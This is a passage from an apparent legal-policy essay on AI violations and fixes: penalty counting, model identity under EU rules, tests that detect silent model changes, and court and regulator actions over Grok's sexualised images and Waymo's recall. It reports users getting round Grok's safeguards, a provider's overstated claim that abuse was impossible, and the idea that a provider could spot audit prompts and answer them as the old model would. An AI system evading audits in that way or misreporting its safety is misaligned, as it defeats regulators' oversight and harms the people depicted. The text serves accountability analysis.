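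Ethicon also complained that no reported decision had upheld such a large penalty under these laws. The court answered that the penalty was large mostly because of Ethicon's own conduct. It quoted a 2020 federal ruling that a company can't complain about an enormous penalty if it is enormous only "because the number of violations reaches the stratosphere". That reasoning suits a company that deliberately deceived people for 17 years, but it is less convincing for an AI provider with good safeguards, whose violations may be numerous mainly because it has a huge number of users.

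Legislatures can also cap the total penalty. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil penalties* for unsafe consumer products, a company that knowingly breaks certain rules commits a separate offence for each product involved. The penalty is up to $100,000 per offence, but no more than $15 million for "any related series of violations," before adjustments for inflation. At the full rate, 150 violations reach the cap. A company whose model produced 15,000 forbidden outputs would therefore face the same maximum as one whose model produced 1,500, and the patch would again not lower it. A cap preserves the incentive to improve only if the penalty per violation is low enough that most companies stay below the cap.

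### Incidents and variants

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures, defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly harms, or nearly harms, people, property or the environment. If a further incident involves the same AI system, the same causes and similar harms as one already in the database, editors call it a variant and group it under the original incident instead of listing it separately.

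By these definitions, the 15,000 outputs before the patch would probably be one incident with 14,999 variants, if they all had the same cause. The database helps people learn how AI systems fail, and thousands of entries about one fault would make it less useful. But a provider shouldn't cite its single entry as proof of a single violation, because each variant may have a different victim and the grouping isn't meant to measure total harm.

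The distinction could matter a good deal for laws that penalise unreported incidents. New York's RAISE Act gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Suppose a developer has 80 such incidents, all from one fault, and reports none of them. If each is a separate violation, the maximum penalty is $80 million in California and $238 million in New York. If all 80 are variants of one incident, it is $1 million in either state.

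The RAISE Act lets a developer amend a report when it learns more about an incident, and amending would be a sensible way to add variants. But the penalty clause refers to failing to report "an incident", so a developer that puts 80 events into one report risks being penalized for not reporting them separately, unless the regulator has agreed to a combined report. Later events are also harder to treat as variants after a patch, because the database requires variants to involve the same AI system, and a provider that has just changed its model may say it is no longer the same system.

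## Does updating the model end the violation or carry it over?

Providers update their models often, so the version that produced the forbidden outputs may have been replaced by the time a case reaches court. The provider can then argue that the violation ended with that version, and that any later forbidden outputs are a new violation involving a different model. To judge that argument, a court has to decide what must stay the same for the violation to count as continuing. It could look at the model's weights, the product's name, the cause of the behaviour or the provider's duty.

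### Weights, name, cause or duty

The most precise test is whether the model's weights have stayed the same, because two files of numbers are either identical or not. But weights change too easily. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on as little as a single example, and even that altered the weights slightly. If a violation lasted only as long as the weights did, a provider could end it every night with one training step that served no other purpose. The test would also count a violation as continuing if a filter blocked every forbidden output, because a filter need not change the weights.

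Users see a product's name and complaints usually mention it, but the provider controls it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to an entirely different model. A provider can also sell one model under two names. The name matters most in advertising cases, where the violation is a false claim about a named product.

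The cause is closer to what needs fixing. If a model makes fake nudes because its training data contained a lot of pornography, a successor trained on the same data may well do the same, and it seems right to call that the same problem. But causes are hard to prove, as in the water pollution cases.

A provider's duty stays the same whichever model it runs. Gwaltney modified its treatment works in 1983, and the courts still treated its nitrogen breaches before and after the change as one ongoing violation of the same limit. Duty seems the best starting point, since the law imposes duties on companies rather than on model files. But relying on duty alone would make two unrelated failures five years apart one violation just because the same rule forbids both. A court could avoid this by also requiring either that the failures share a cause or that no real period of compliance separates them.

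### Existing rules on when a model is new

The European Union has the most detailed rules on model identity. They appear in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which cover models that can do many different tasks. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training. Everything the original provider does to the model afterwards belongs to the same lifecycle. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that this includes fine-tuning after release, and that fine-tuning by the original provider never creates a new model.

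Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this company becomes a provider itself only if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Its obligations then cover only the modification. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that it can use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", and a third of 10²³ for others.

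Compute is a poor measure of whether a modification is dangerous. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵, but fine-tuning that removes the model's refusals may need only a tiny fraction of that. The guidelines leave some room for this because, according to Slaughter and May, the threshold is an indicative test of whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. The EU's compute thresholds are also ageing. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that the Commission had not committed to updating one that dates from 2023.

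Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must have the system assessed again after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. A provider can avoid reassessment for some routine updates by describing them in advance.

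The European Union's 2026 amendments did not change that definition. They also kept the Act's exemption for older high-risk systems but delayed the dates. The requirements for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption may discourage repairs, because a provider that redesigns an exempt system to fix a fault could then have to meet all the requirements.

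Under the amended Act, a company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified system in place of the original provider. The original provider must normally still help the new one, for instance by telling it about known limitations and failure modes.

California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law sets no threshold for substantial modification, but large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. A large developer can therefore set a fairly high threshold, though it risks a penalty if it ignores its own criteria.

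These rules determine who must document, assess or disclose a model, but none of them determines when a violation ends. The Commission's lifecycle rule is still worth borrowing, because it stops a provider from claiming that fine-tuning has produced a new model with no past violations. It would not settle cases under the EU's nudification ban, which applies to AI systems rather than models, because adding a filter changes the system even if the model stays the same.

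### Five changes to the running example

In the running example, the deployed system handles 50 million requests a day and produces 500 forbidden outputs. The table shows whether the original violation continues after each of five changes, if the provider's duty is to have adequate safeguards, as under the EU's ban.

| Change | Judged by weights | Judged by product name | Judged by cause | Judged by duty |
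|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider adds a filter | Continues | Continues | Continues behind the filter | Ends if safeguards are now adequate |
| The provider fine-tunes the weights | Ends | Continues | Continues unless training removed the cause | Ends if safeguards are now adequate |
| A successor has the same flaw | Ends | Continues only under the same name | Continues | Continues |
| Business customers keep the old version | Continues | Continues if the name is the same | Continues | Continues |
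| Users have already downloaded the weights | Continues in every copy | Ends if the provider withdraws the product | Continues in every copy | Depends on what the provider can still do |

Suppose a new filter catches nine in ten forbidden outputs but lets 50 a day through. Only the provider could still be in violation. It would be if it has a duty to prevent forbidden outputs, but perhaps not if it only has to maintain adequate safeguards. If the weights themselves are unlawful, as the Munich court held for song lyrics, even a perfect filter would not end the violation.

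Suppose the provider fine-tunes the model every week and the system still produces 50 forbidden outputs a day. If violations are judged by weights, the provider commits 52 separate violations a year, each lasting a week. This would help the provider with time limits, because the older violations would expire, but it could hurt if a court imposed one penalty per model. If violations are judged by the other three criteria, the weekly updates make no difference unless they remove the cause or make the safeguards adequate. If a customer removes the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it and then offers it to the public, the customer is the most obvious violator.

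Suppose a model runs from 1 March 2027 to 1 March 2029, when a successor with the same flaw replaces it and runs until 1 March 2031. The EU's AI Office has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. If the two models are part of one infringement, the Office has until March 2036 to penalise all of it, but if they are separate infringements, it has only until March 2034 to impose a fine for the old model. The later date seems more likely, because the five-year rule covers "continuing or repeated" infringements, and a successor with the same flaw looks like a repetition even if it is a new model. The Commission's guidelines would treat the successor as new only if it came from a new pre-training run, which outsiders often can't determine.

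Companies that build software on a model often want it to stay exactly the same, so providers keep old versions available. Suppose a provider patches its consumer app, but 2 million of the 50 million daily requests still go to the old version. At the old rate of 1 forbidden output per 100,000 requests, those produce 20 forbidden outputs a day. The other 48 million requests, at the new rate of 1 in a million, produce 48. The old version then handles 4% of the traffic but produces 29% of the forbidden outputs, so it would be misleading for the provider to announce that it had fixed the product.

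The provider is still in violation if the old version lacks adequate safeguards, even if it put that version on the market before the EU's ban took effect. The practices had to stop by that date, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, and the exemption for older high-risk systems expressly leaves the Act's prohibitions in force. A business customer that sells its own product built on the old version is also a provider under the Act, so it needs its own safeguards, unlike a customer that only uses the model internally.

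A provider that has published its weights can release a corrected version but can't change the copies people already have. Judged by weights or cause, the violation might never end, even though the provider no longer controls those copies. Judging by the provider's duty is fairer. Under the preamble to the European Union's amendments, when people get around the safeguards, the provider need only take corrective measures that are reasonable for the specific system, given how it was released, including whether it was open-source. Reasonable measures would probably include replacing the download and warning known users, but not tracking down every copy.

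Others may be in violation by then. A company that runs an old copy as a public service takes on a provider's duty for that service. A business that uses a copy to make fake nudes breaks the ban on use. The Act's duties for users don't cover purely personal use, so authorities would have to use other laws, such as criminal law, against someone who makes such images at home.

### How outsiders can detect a change

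All of this assumes that people know when the model changed, but providers don't always announce changes or even notice them. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues recount that in 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's responses worse for weeks before anyone detected them, affecting 16% of requests to one model at the peak. Although outsiders can't inspect a hosted model's weights, they can send it the same prompts at different times and test whether the replies still follow the same pattern.

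*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes an early version of this approach. The researchers collected about 10 replies to each of 25 prompts from a model and compared them with replies from a reference copy. Their test counts how often two replies have the same token in the same position. If the model is unchanged, replies from the two sets should match about as often as replies within one set do. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as a watermark or reduced numerical precision. It could also detect fine-tuning on code when the test prompts came from Wikipedia. In summer 2024, the researchers checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta released.

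*You've Changed* (2025) applies a different statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, to large samples of text that a model produced at different times. It also proposes that developers share the work of collecting this text through community-run "observatories".

Much cheaper tests soon followed. In a 2025 study, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave its top candidates. They averaged the logarithms of these probabilities over 10 replies from each version and measured the gap between the averages. To check whether chance could explain the gap, they repeatedly shuffled the replies into random groups and counted how often the groups differed by at least as much.

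The researchers measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that a test ranks a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a set of mostly small changes to five open models, the new method scored 0.915 and Model Equality Testing scored 0.67. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 with the new method, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. The new method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, though a lighter kind called LoRA was harder to detect.

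The researchers then checked 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months. At a 5% false alarm rate, hourly checks would produce about 438 false alarms a year for each service, so they set a much stricter threshold. They still found 37 suspected changes, including one to xAI's Grok 4. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI did not reply, and two hosting companies said they could not share details. The method's main limitation is that it needs the probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many models, returned them.

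Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues removed that requirement in 2026 by looking for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. At temperature 0, the model answers such a prompt sometimes with one token and sometimes with the other, as in the example of Richard Feynman's birthplace. A tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then always gives the same token. The test sends five of these prompts three times each. If the tied tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives three identical replies to any one prompt a quarter of the time, but does so on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 tests.

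The test scored 0.9 overall and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning, using those 15 requests and 50 earlier replies per prompt for comparison. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes in 8 of 53 commercial services. One of these changes was Together AI's replacement of the Mistral model, which the company confirmed in its public changelog.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent test that can also help identify which model is running. It asks a model to pick from short lists of options such as numbers, letters or colours. Models favour different options, so how often a model gives each answer helps identify it. The test sends five prompts 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per prompt. In trials, the service claimed to run one of four models but sometimes ran another. The test was right more than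 99.5% of the time for each of the four, and each test cost less than five cents.

In simulations, the method could also estimate what share of requests went to a substitute model. With 50 answers per prompt and an even split between two models, the typical error was about 6 percentage points. Such estimates could help an investigator tell whether a provider had moved all its traffic to a patched version or only half. But the investigator would need fingerprints of both versions, and a patched version may resemble the original much more closely than the models in these simulations resembled each other.

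The fingerprint also changed when Miao and colleagues kept the same model but altered its instructions or sampling settings. This is a drawback for a customer checking whether a reseller has swapped the model, but it can be useful to a court, which cares about the whole deployed system, because new instructions may have caused the forbidden outputs to return.

### Changes that the tests miss

These tests can show that something changed, but not whether the change fixed anything. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a model update from new hardware or software on the servers. They also warn that a provider could recognise the test requests and answer them as the old model would have. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Model Equality Testing to check resellers, cautions that a pass does not certify that a service is running the right model, because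 the test covers only the samples examined.

The tests' most serious weakness for detecting violations is that many use harmless prompts. A filter that blocks requests for fake nudes won't affect how a chatbot replies to the letter "x" or which colour it picks. The provider could add the filter in March and remove it in April without these tests detecting either change. Investigators therefore also need to send requests close to the forbidden ones, but doing so without permission may be unlawful in some cases, such as requests for child sexual abuse material. Image generators would need other tests, since these compare text.

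Outsiders also need samples from before the change, and they can't collect those afterwards. A regulator should therefore start sampling when the first credible complaints arrive. If the provider later says it patched the model on 1 March, the regulator can check whether the outputs changed around that date. If they change again on 20 April, the tests the provider ran in March may no longer apply to the system people are using.

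## What have courts made of xAI's claims to have fixed Grok?

In March 2026, Judge E.A. Messer of the Amsterdam District Court found good reason to doubt xAI's claim that it had fixed its chatbot Grok, which also makes and edits pictures. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, had sued xAI and the two companies that run the social network X. The court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) prohibited xAI from making or spreading sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their consent. It was the first European ruling to impose a binding injunction on an AI image generator over such images, according to Jahangir's *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (2026). The decision is provisional because it came from summary proceedings, a fast procedure, so a full trial could still go the other way.

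### From launch to denial

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes three ways to use Grok: a chatbot built into X, an account called @Grok that replies in public threads, and a standalone app and website. In late December 2025, xAI added a button that let people on X edit each other's pictures, and users soon used it to sexualise pictures of women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

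The companies made several changes in January 2026:

- On 4 January, by its own account, xAI strengthened its safeguards against sexualised images of children.
- On 9 January, X limited image generation to paying users, although the standalone app stayed free, as Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported.
- On 14 January, X announced technical measures to stop the @Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing. These applied to paying users too, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).
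- By 20 January, xAI later said, it had restricted such images on the chatbot in X, the @Grok account and the website.

The Canadian report cites figures from AI Forensics, a non-profit, that suggest a large early improvement. More than half of the Grok images the group sampled from the last week of December showed people in minimal clothing, compared with close to 10% on 13 and 14 January. Most of that drop came before X announced its filter, so the limit to paying users may explain much of it.

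Reporters soon found gaps in the safeguards. On 16 January, The Guardian reported that it had used Grok to turn photographs of fully clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis, and that it could post these on X with no sign of moderation. Nine reporters tested Grok again for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) and found that it still made sexualised images of people after being told they had not consented. The version of that report in the Irish Examiner, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, said that the @Grok account had stopped producing the same flood of images but that the chatbot still made them on request. The safeguards may also have covered women better than men, judging by Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026).

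Offlimits wrote to the companies on 4 February, telling them to stop, and served its summons on 24 February. The companies' lawyers first replied on 6 March, saying that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permits the generation of intimate images of real people without consent, or of child sexual abuse material.

When the two sides met on 9 March, Offlimits said its tests had shown otherwise but gave no details. The lawyers wrote the same day to ask for the account and tool used, the exact prompts, the dates and the results. Offlimits tested Grok again after the meeting and obtained a sexualised video of a real man, made from a photograph, and a sexualised image of an invented girl whose age it estimated at about 14. It sent examples to the lawyers on 11 March, the day before the hearing.

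### Why the judge doubted the fix

The companies told Judge Messer that their safeguards made it impossible to get child sexual abuse material out of Grok, but also that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance. The judge pointed out the conflict in paragraph 4.15 of the judgment. The first claim means that the violation rate, p, is zero, but the second means that it may not be. xAI could have avoided the contradiction by claiming only that p was very low and offering test results to prove it, but the judgment mentions no such results.

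The judge also didn't see why the January measures covered the chatbot in X and the website but apparently not the standalone app. If so, anyone Grok refused on the website could have tried the app.

The video of 9 March hurt the companies' case most. They did not dispute that Grok had made it without checking whether the man had consented. Judge Messer stressed in paragraph 4.17 that this happened on the same day as the companies' categorical denial, although the judgment's own chronology dates the denial to the letter of 6 March. The error hardly matters, because the companies maintained the same position at the hearing.

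The image of the girl counted for less. It contained no explicit nudity, and nobody can establish the age of a person who doesn't exist, so the judge left open whether it was illegal. But the judge thought it showed that users could push the limits, which added to the doubt.

xAI's best evidence was that the companies had repeated Offlimits's prompts and Grok had refused them. Judge Messer held in paragraph 4.19 that this did not dispel the doubt. The judgment gives little explanation, but the conclusion makes sense statistically. One success disproves a claim that something is impossible, whereas a refusal doesn't prove the claim, since a model can refuse a request in one run and answer it in the next. If a prompt works one time in five, three reruns will all fail about half the time. How many reruns would be informative depends on how low a rate xAI wanted to prove.

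The refusals have other possible explanations. The companies ran the prompts on the chatbot inside X, and the judgment doesn't specify whether Offlimits had used the same one. xAI could also have changed the system after 9 March. In that case, the refusals would suggest that Grok had improved since then, but they would not show that Offlimits's test was wrong.

The companies also told the judge that they had not tested prompts mentioning underage ages, because the law prohibits it. A ban on such material can indeed stop a provider from checking that its model won't make it. But it meant the companies were calling a result impossible without having tried to produce it.

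In the American water pollution cases, plaintiffs had to prove that another breach was likely. Offlimits only had to raise justified doubt, and xAI then had to show that its safeguards worked. This split of the burden seems fair, because xAI could run thousands of tests on its own system and Offlimits could not, but it meant that nobody estimated p. The judgment doesn't record how many attempts Offlimits made, so the video could have come from the first try or the five-hundredth. The number was irrelevant to a claim of impossibility, but a court would need it to apply a rate duty.

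The Privacy Commissioner of Canada reached a similar conclusion in June. The Commissioner accepted that the companies now had several layers of safeguards but found that they had not shown the safeguards worked, and so could not treat the complaint as resolved. When the office asked for an estimate of the number of harmful images, xAI said it could not reliably produce one for the standalone app. Without that estimate, xAI would struggle to prove that the images had stopped.

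The Commissioner had recommended that xAI suspend its image generator until it could show that the safeguards worked. xAI refused but promised quarterly reports and independent audits, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. The Commissioner has no power to force the companies to comply.

### Blaming the users

xAI's main defence is that users misuse the tool. It told the Canadian investigators that some of them had used innocent-looking words to get round its safeguards. In July 2026 it sued one of its own users, as Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November. The company replied that people had deliberately broken its terms and worked to circumvent its safeguards, and that it had promptly tightened them, as Harrison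 Dupré reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026).

This argument has some force in deciding whom to punish, since someone who uses Grok to undress a classmate has done wrong, whatever xAI did. But Offlimits sought an order to stop the images, not damages. Judge Messer held that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent such images, whether or not it is liable for what users request.

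xAI also had a fair complaint about the way Offlimits handled its tests. An engineer who hears only that Grok still makes forbidden images can't find the fault, and details that arrive the day before a hearing leave little time to look for it. Offlimits may have feared that xAI would block those exact prompts and declare the problem solved. But the companies had ignored Offlimits's letter for a month, and xAI didn't need anybody else's prompts to test its own product.

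The January changes seem to have helped. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) summarises an investigation by WIRED. Researchers told WIRED that the filters appeared to have reduced undressing images of real people, and that users of deepfake forums were complaining about the restrictions. A court applying a process duty would have to give xAI credit for that, but it would also ask why other companies' chatbots refused requests that Grok accepted.

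### What would count as a day of breach?

The judgment orders xAI to pay Offlimits €100,000 for each day or part of a day on which it breaks one of the prohibitions. The same penalty applies if xAI fails to confirm in writing that it has complied and to explain how. xAI's penalties are capped at €10 million, which it would reach after 100 days. X's American and Irish companies face separate penalties of the same size if they keep offering Grok on X while it breaks the order. Together the three could owe €300,000 a day, up to €30 million. That maximum is about a fifteenth of the €460 million or more that SpaceX has put on its legal risks from Grok, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

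xAI is in breach when Grok produces a forbidden image of a Dutch resident. One such image at any time of day incurs the same penalty as 10,000 spread over the day. If Grok made these images at random, at an average of one a day, about 63% of days would have at least one, and xAI would reach the maximum penalty after about 158 days. At an average of one image every ten days, it would take nearly three years.

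The X companies may not offer Grok on X for as long as Grok "acts in breach" of the prohibitions, but it is less clear how this applies between outputs. If Grok makes a forbidden image on Monday and another on Friday, it is arguable whether offering it on Wednesday is a breach. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, reads the ban as lasting while people can still exploit Grok to make illegal content, which would include Wednesday. The court's Dutch text uses "handelt" ("acts"), which favours the narrower reading, under which Wednesday would not count. Companies facing a penalty of €100,000 a day can reasonably expect a court to keep to the wording.

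Offlimits would also have trouble proving a violation for each day. It would need an image of someone who lives in the Netherlands and did not consent, and Grok keeps its outputs private by default. Offlimits could run its own tests, but xAI might argue that anyone who volunteers a photograph for a test has consented to the result. The confirmation letter is much easier to check, since Offlimits knows whether it has received one.

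Judge Messer attached the penalties partly because the companies had said categorically that they had made such images impossible. The judge reasoned in paragraph 4.25 that if this were true, they would never have to pay. The penalties hold them to that claim, although they also said that nobody can guarantee 100% compliance. If the second claim is right, xAI will probably break the order eventually, even with excellent safeguards, unless it switches the feature off. The judge's reasons mostly concern whether the safeguards work, but the order itself imposes an outcome duty.

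xAI might try to reopen that point. Dutch procedural law lets a court lift or reduce a penalty of this kind when compliance is impossible. Offlimits would presumably answer that xAI can always comply by disabling the editing of real people.

The order protects only residents of the Netherlands, but Offlimits (2026) argued after the ruling that the ban in effect applies worldwide, because Grok doesn't check where the people in its pictures live. A company that can't tell who those residents are would have to refuse such requests for everyone. Neither side appears to have reported an appeal or the payment of any penalty by early December 2026.

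### Old images and new ones

In June 2026, WIRED examined hundreds of public links on Grok.com and found dozens of sexualised images and videos, some of which depicted celebrities and a US congresswoman. Some outlets treated this as proof that the fix had failed. Social Media Today, for example, concluded that Grok was still generating fake nudes.

The links alone don't prove that Grok was still making new images after the January filters, because Grok.com hides when each image was made. An image found in June could be older than the filters. Users had shared some of the links on X only days earlier, but people can share old images too. Clubic reported that guides to getting round the filters were circulating openly, which is another reason to suspect that Grok was still making new images. xAI's logs could show when each image was made. Sometimes the content also helps with dating, since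 a video made from a photograph taken in May can't date from January.

The difference affects both the evidence a court needs and the remedy:

| | An old image is still online | The model makes a new image |
|---|---|---|
| What proves it | A working link | A dated test or a log entry |
| What stops it | Deleting the image | Patching the system or switching off the feature |
| Does it show that a patch was incomplete? | No | Yes, if the patch was meant to block such images |
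| Is it a breach of the Amsterdam order? | Possibly, as distribution | Yes, if it undresses a Dutch resident without consent |

The Amsterdam order covers distributing images as well as generating them. Offlimits could therefore argue that an image made in January and still public in June put xAI in breach every day after the order took effect, even on days when Grok generated no forbidden images. xAI could reply that a stored image is only a continuing effect of an act that ended in January. The American court took a similar view in the case about Cynthia Foss's videos, but left open whether each day online is a new display. Offlimits would have the better argument, because xAI runs the site and can take an image down.

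A provider can also finish deleting existing images, at least from its own servers. After WIRED's inquiry, the images disappeared from Grok.com and X removed the links, according to IBTimes UK. A court can reasonably demand that xAI remove every illegal image it knows about, even if the court accepts that nobody can stop every new one. But a provider shouldn't present deleting old images as proof that its model no longer makes such images.

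### A permanent fix for one person

In January, Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, condemned the use of AI to undress women, and users then prompted Grok to make sexualised images of her. She wants xAI to delete the existing images and prevent new ones, but only those of her. She sued xAI at the High Court in London in June and asked for a compliance order in July, as Stanciuc reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making* (2026).

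Asato's claim rests on misuse of private information, a civil wrong in English law, and on several articles of the UK's data protection law, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images*. One of these articles requires companies to build data protection into their systems. She seeks damages, a declaration that xAI broke the law, and an order under section 167 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets a court tell a company what it must do to comply. The order would require xAI to delete every copy of the images and adopt "effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok can't generate images of her or train on her data.

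xAI could produce evidence that its measures were effective by testing Grok on a given day, but no test can show that they are permanent. The word would matter most when xAI updates Grok. A new model released in 2028 would also have to refuse images of Asato, even if it shared no weights with the one that made them, so she would not have to bring a new claim after each update. The order would judge xAI by its duty rather than by the identity of its model.

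To block images of Asato, xAI would probably have to store data about her face, which is awkward in a lawsuit over its use of her data. She could presumably agree to that one use.

Asato also claims that xAI's own instructions to Grok placed no restrictions on sexual content about adults, and that one video depicting her being assaulted contained details no user had requested. If she proves this, xAI will find it much harder to argue that Grok merely does what users ask. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reported on 20 November that the company, now called SpaceXSI, had filed a defence denying liability. The High Court has yet to decide the claim.

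### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X's Irish company, rather than xAI, on 12 January 2026. It is examining whether the company "has failed/is failing" to meet its duties under the Online Safety Act (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). These are mostly process duties, so a fake nude made by Grok and posted on X doesn't automatically put X in breach.

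Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, even for a failure that has ended. But it can ask a court to make advertisers withdraw from X, or internet providers block it, only in the most serious cases of "ongoing non-compliance". The changes that X and xAI have made since January could therefore protect X from being blocked but not from being fined.

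On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation. It had found that, under certain conditions, accounts without a completed age check could still see age-restricted pornography on X. The company changed this at once, and Ofcom decided not to pursue for now whether X had broken its duties to protect children. Ofcom made no finding on that question and may return to it.

That fault was probably much easier to fix than Grok's. An age gate is supposed to apply the same rule to every account, so engineers can find the condition that lets unverified accounts through and check that it no longer does. A generative model, however, may refuse one version of a request and accept another. The rest of Ofcom's case concerns illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. By October, Ofcom had not reached a provisional decision on that part of the case,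 and it planned another update before the end of the year.

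## How do vehicle regulators judge whether a software fix worked?

US vehicle safety law has an established procedure for checking whether a fix worked, which the Amsterdam court did not have for xAI's fix to Grok. After a recall, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate whether the manufacturer's remedy was adequate. In November 2026 it began such an investigation into Waymo, whose driverless taxis had kept passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent this.

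### From evaluation to recall query

A software recall rarely requires anyone to take a car to a garage, because the manufacturer can send the update over the internet. Otherwise the steps are much the same as for faulty brakes:

1. NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, in which it collects reports of the problem and questions the manufacturer. It may follow this with a longer engineering analysis.
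2. If the manufacturer decides to recall the vehicles, it files a report describing the defect, the vehicles affected and the remedy.
3. The manufacturer applies the remedy. In a typical recall it also reports every quarter how many vehicles have received it.
4. If the problem seems to continue, NHTSA can open a recall query into whether the remedy was adequate.

NHTSA looks for defects that create an unreasonable risk to safety, so it has more room than traffic enforcers to tolerate a low rate of failures if the danger is small. Traffic law imposes an outcome duty, which means a city can fine Waymo every time one of its cars illegally passes a school bus.

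### The school-bus recall

The Waymo case began in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, when a driverless Waymo stopped at a school bus that was letting children off, then drove around the front of the bus and past its extended stop arm (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October. It knew of only this incident, but thought similar ones had very likely happened before because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

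Waymo's engineers found a cause that month. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars are designed to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The feature had existed before August without causing this behaviour, so the fault was a regression.

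Waymo sent corrected software to all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed recall 25E084, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December, three weeks after completing the repair. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault. The last citation was on 14 November.

Meanwhile, schools in Austin, Texas, were reporting more incidents. In a letter of 20 November, the Austin school district counted 19. Five had occurred that month after Waymo said it had updated its software (Carrier Management, 2025). Some of these may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would stop operating at those times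 and whether it had a fix (Topka, 2025).

An incident on 1 December happened two weeks after Waymo had updated the last car, so the slow rollout can't explain it. The district said it showed that the changes "did not resolve the issue", according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Waymo's recall report, filed nine days after the incident, doesn't mention it. Perhaps Waymo had traced the incident to a different cause, or the car had received no citation.

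Waymo was more careful than xAI about what it claimed in public. It said it believed the updates had "meaningfully improved" performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). One more incident could disprove xAI's claim of impossibility, but not Waymo's claim, which is about the violation rate.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

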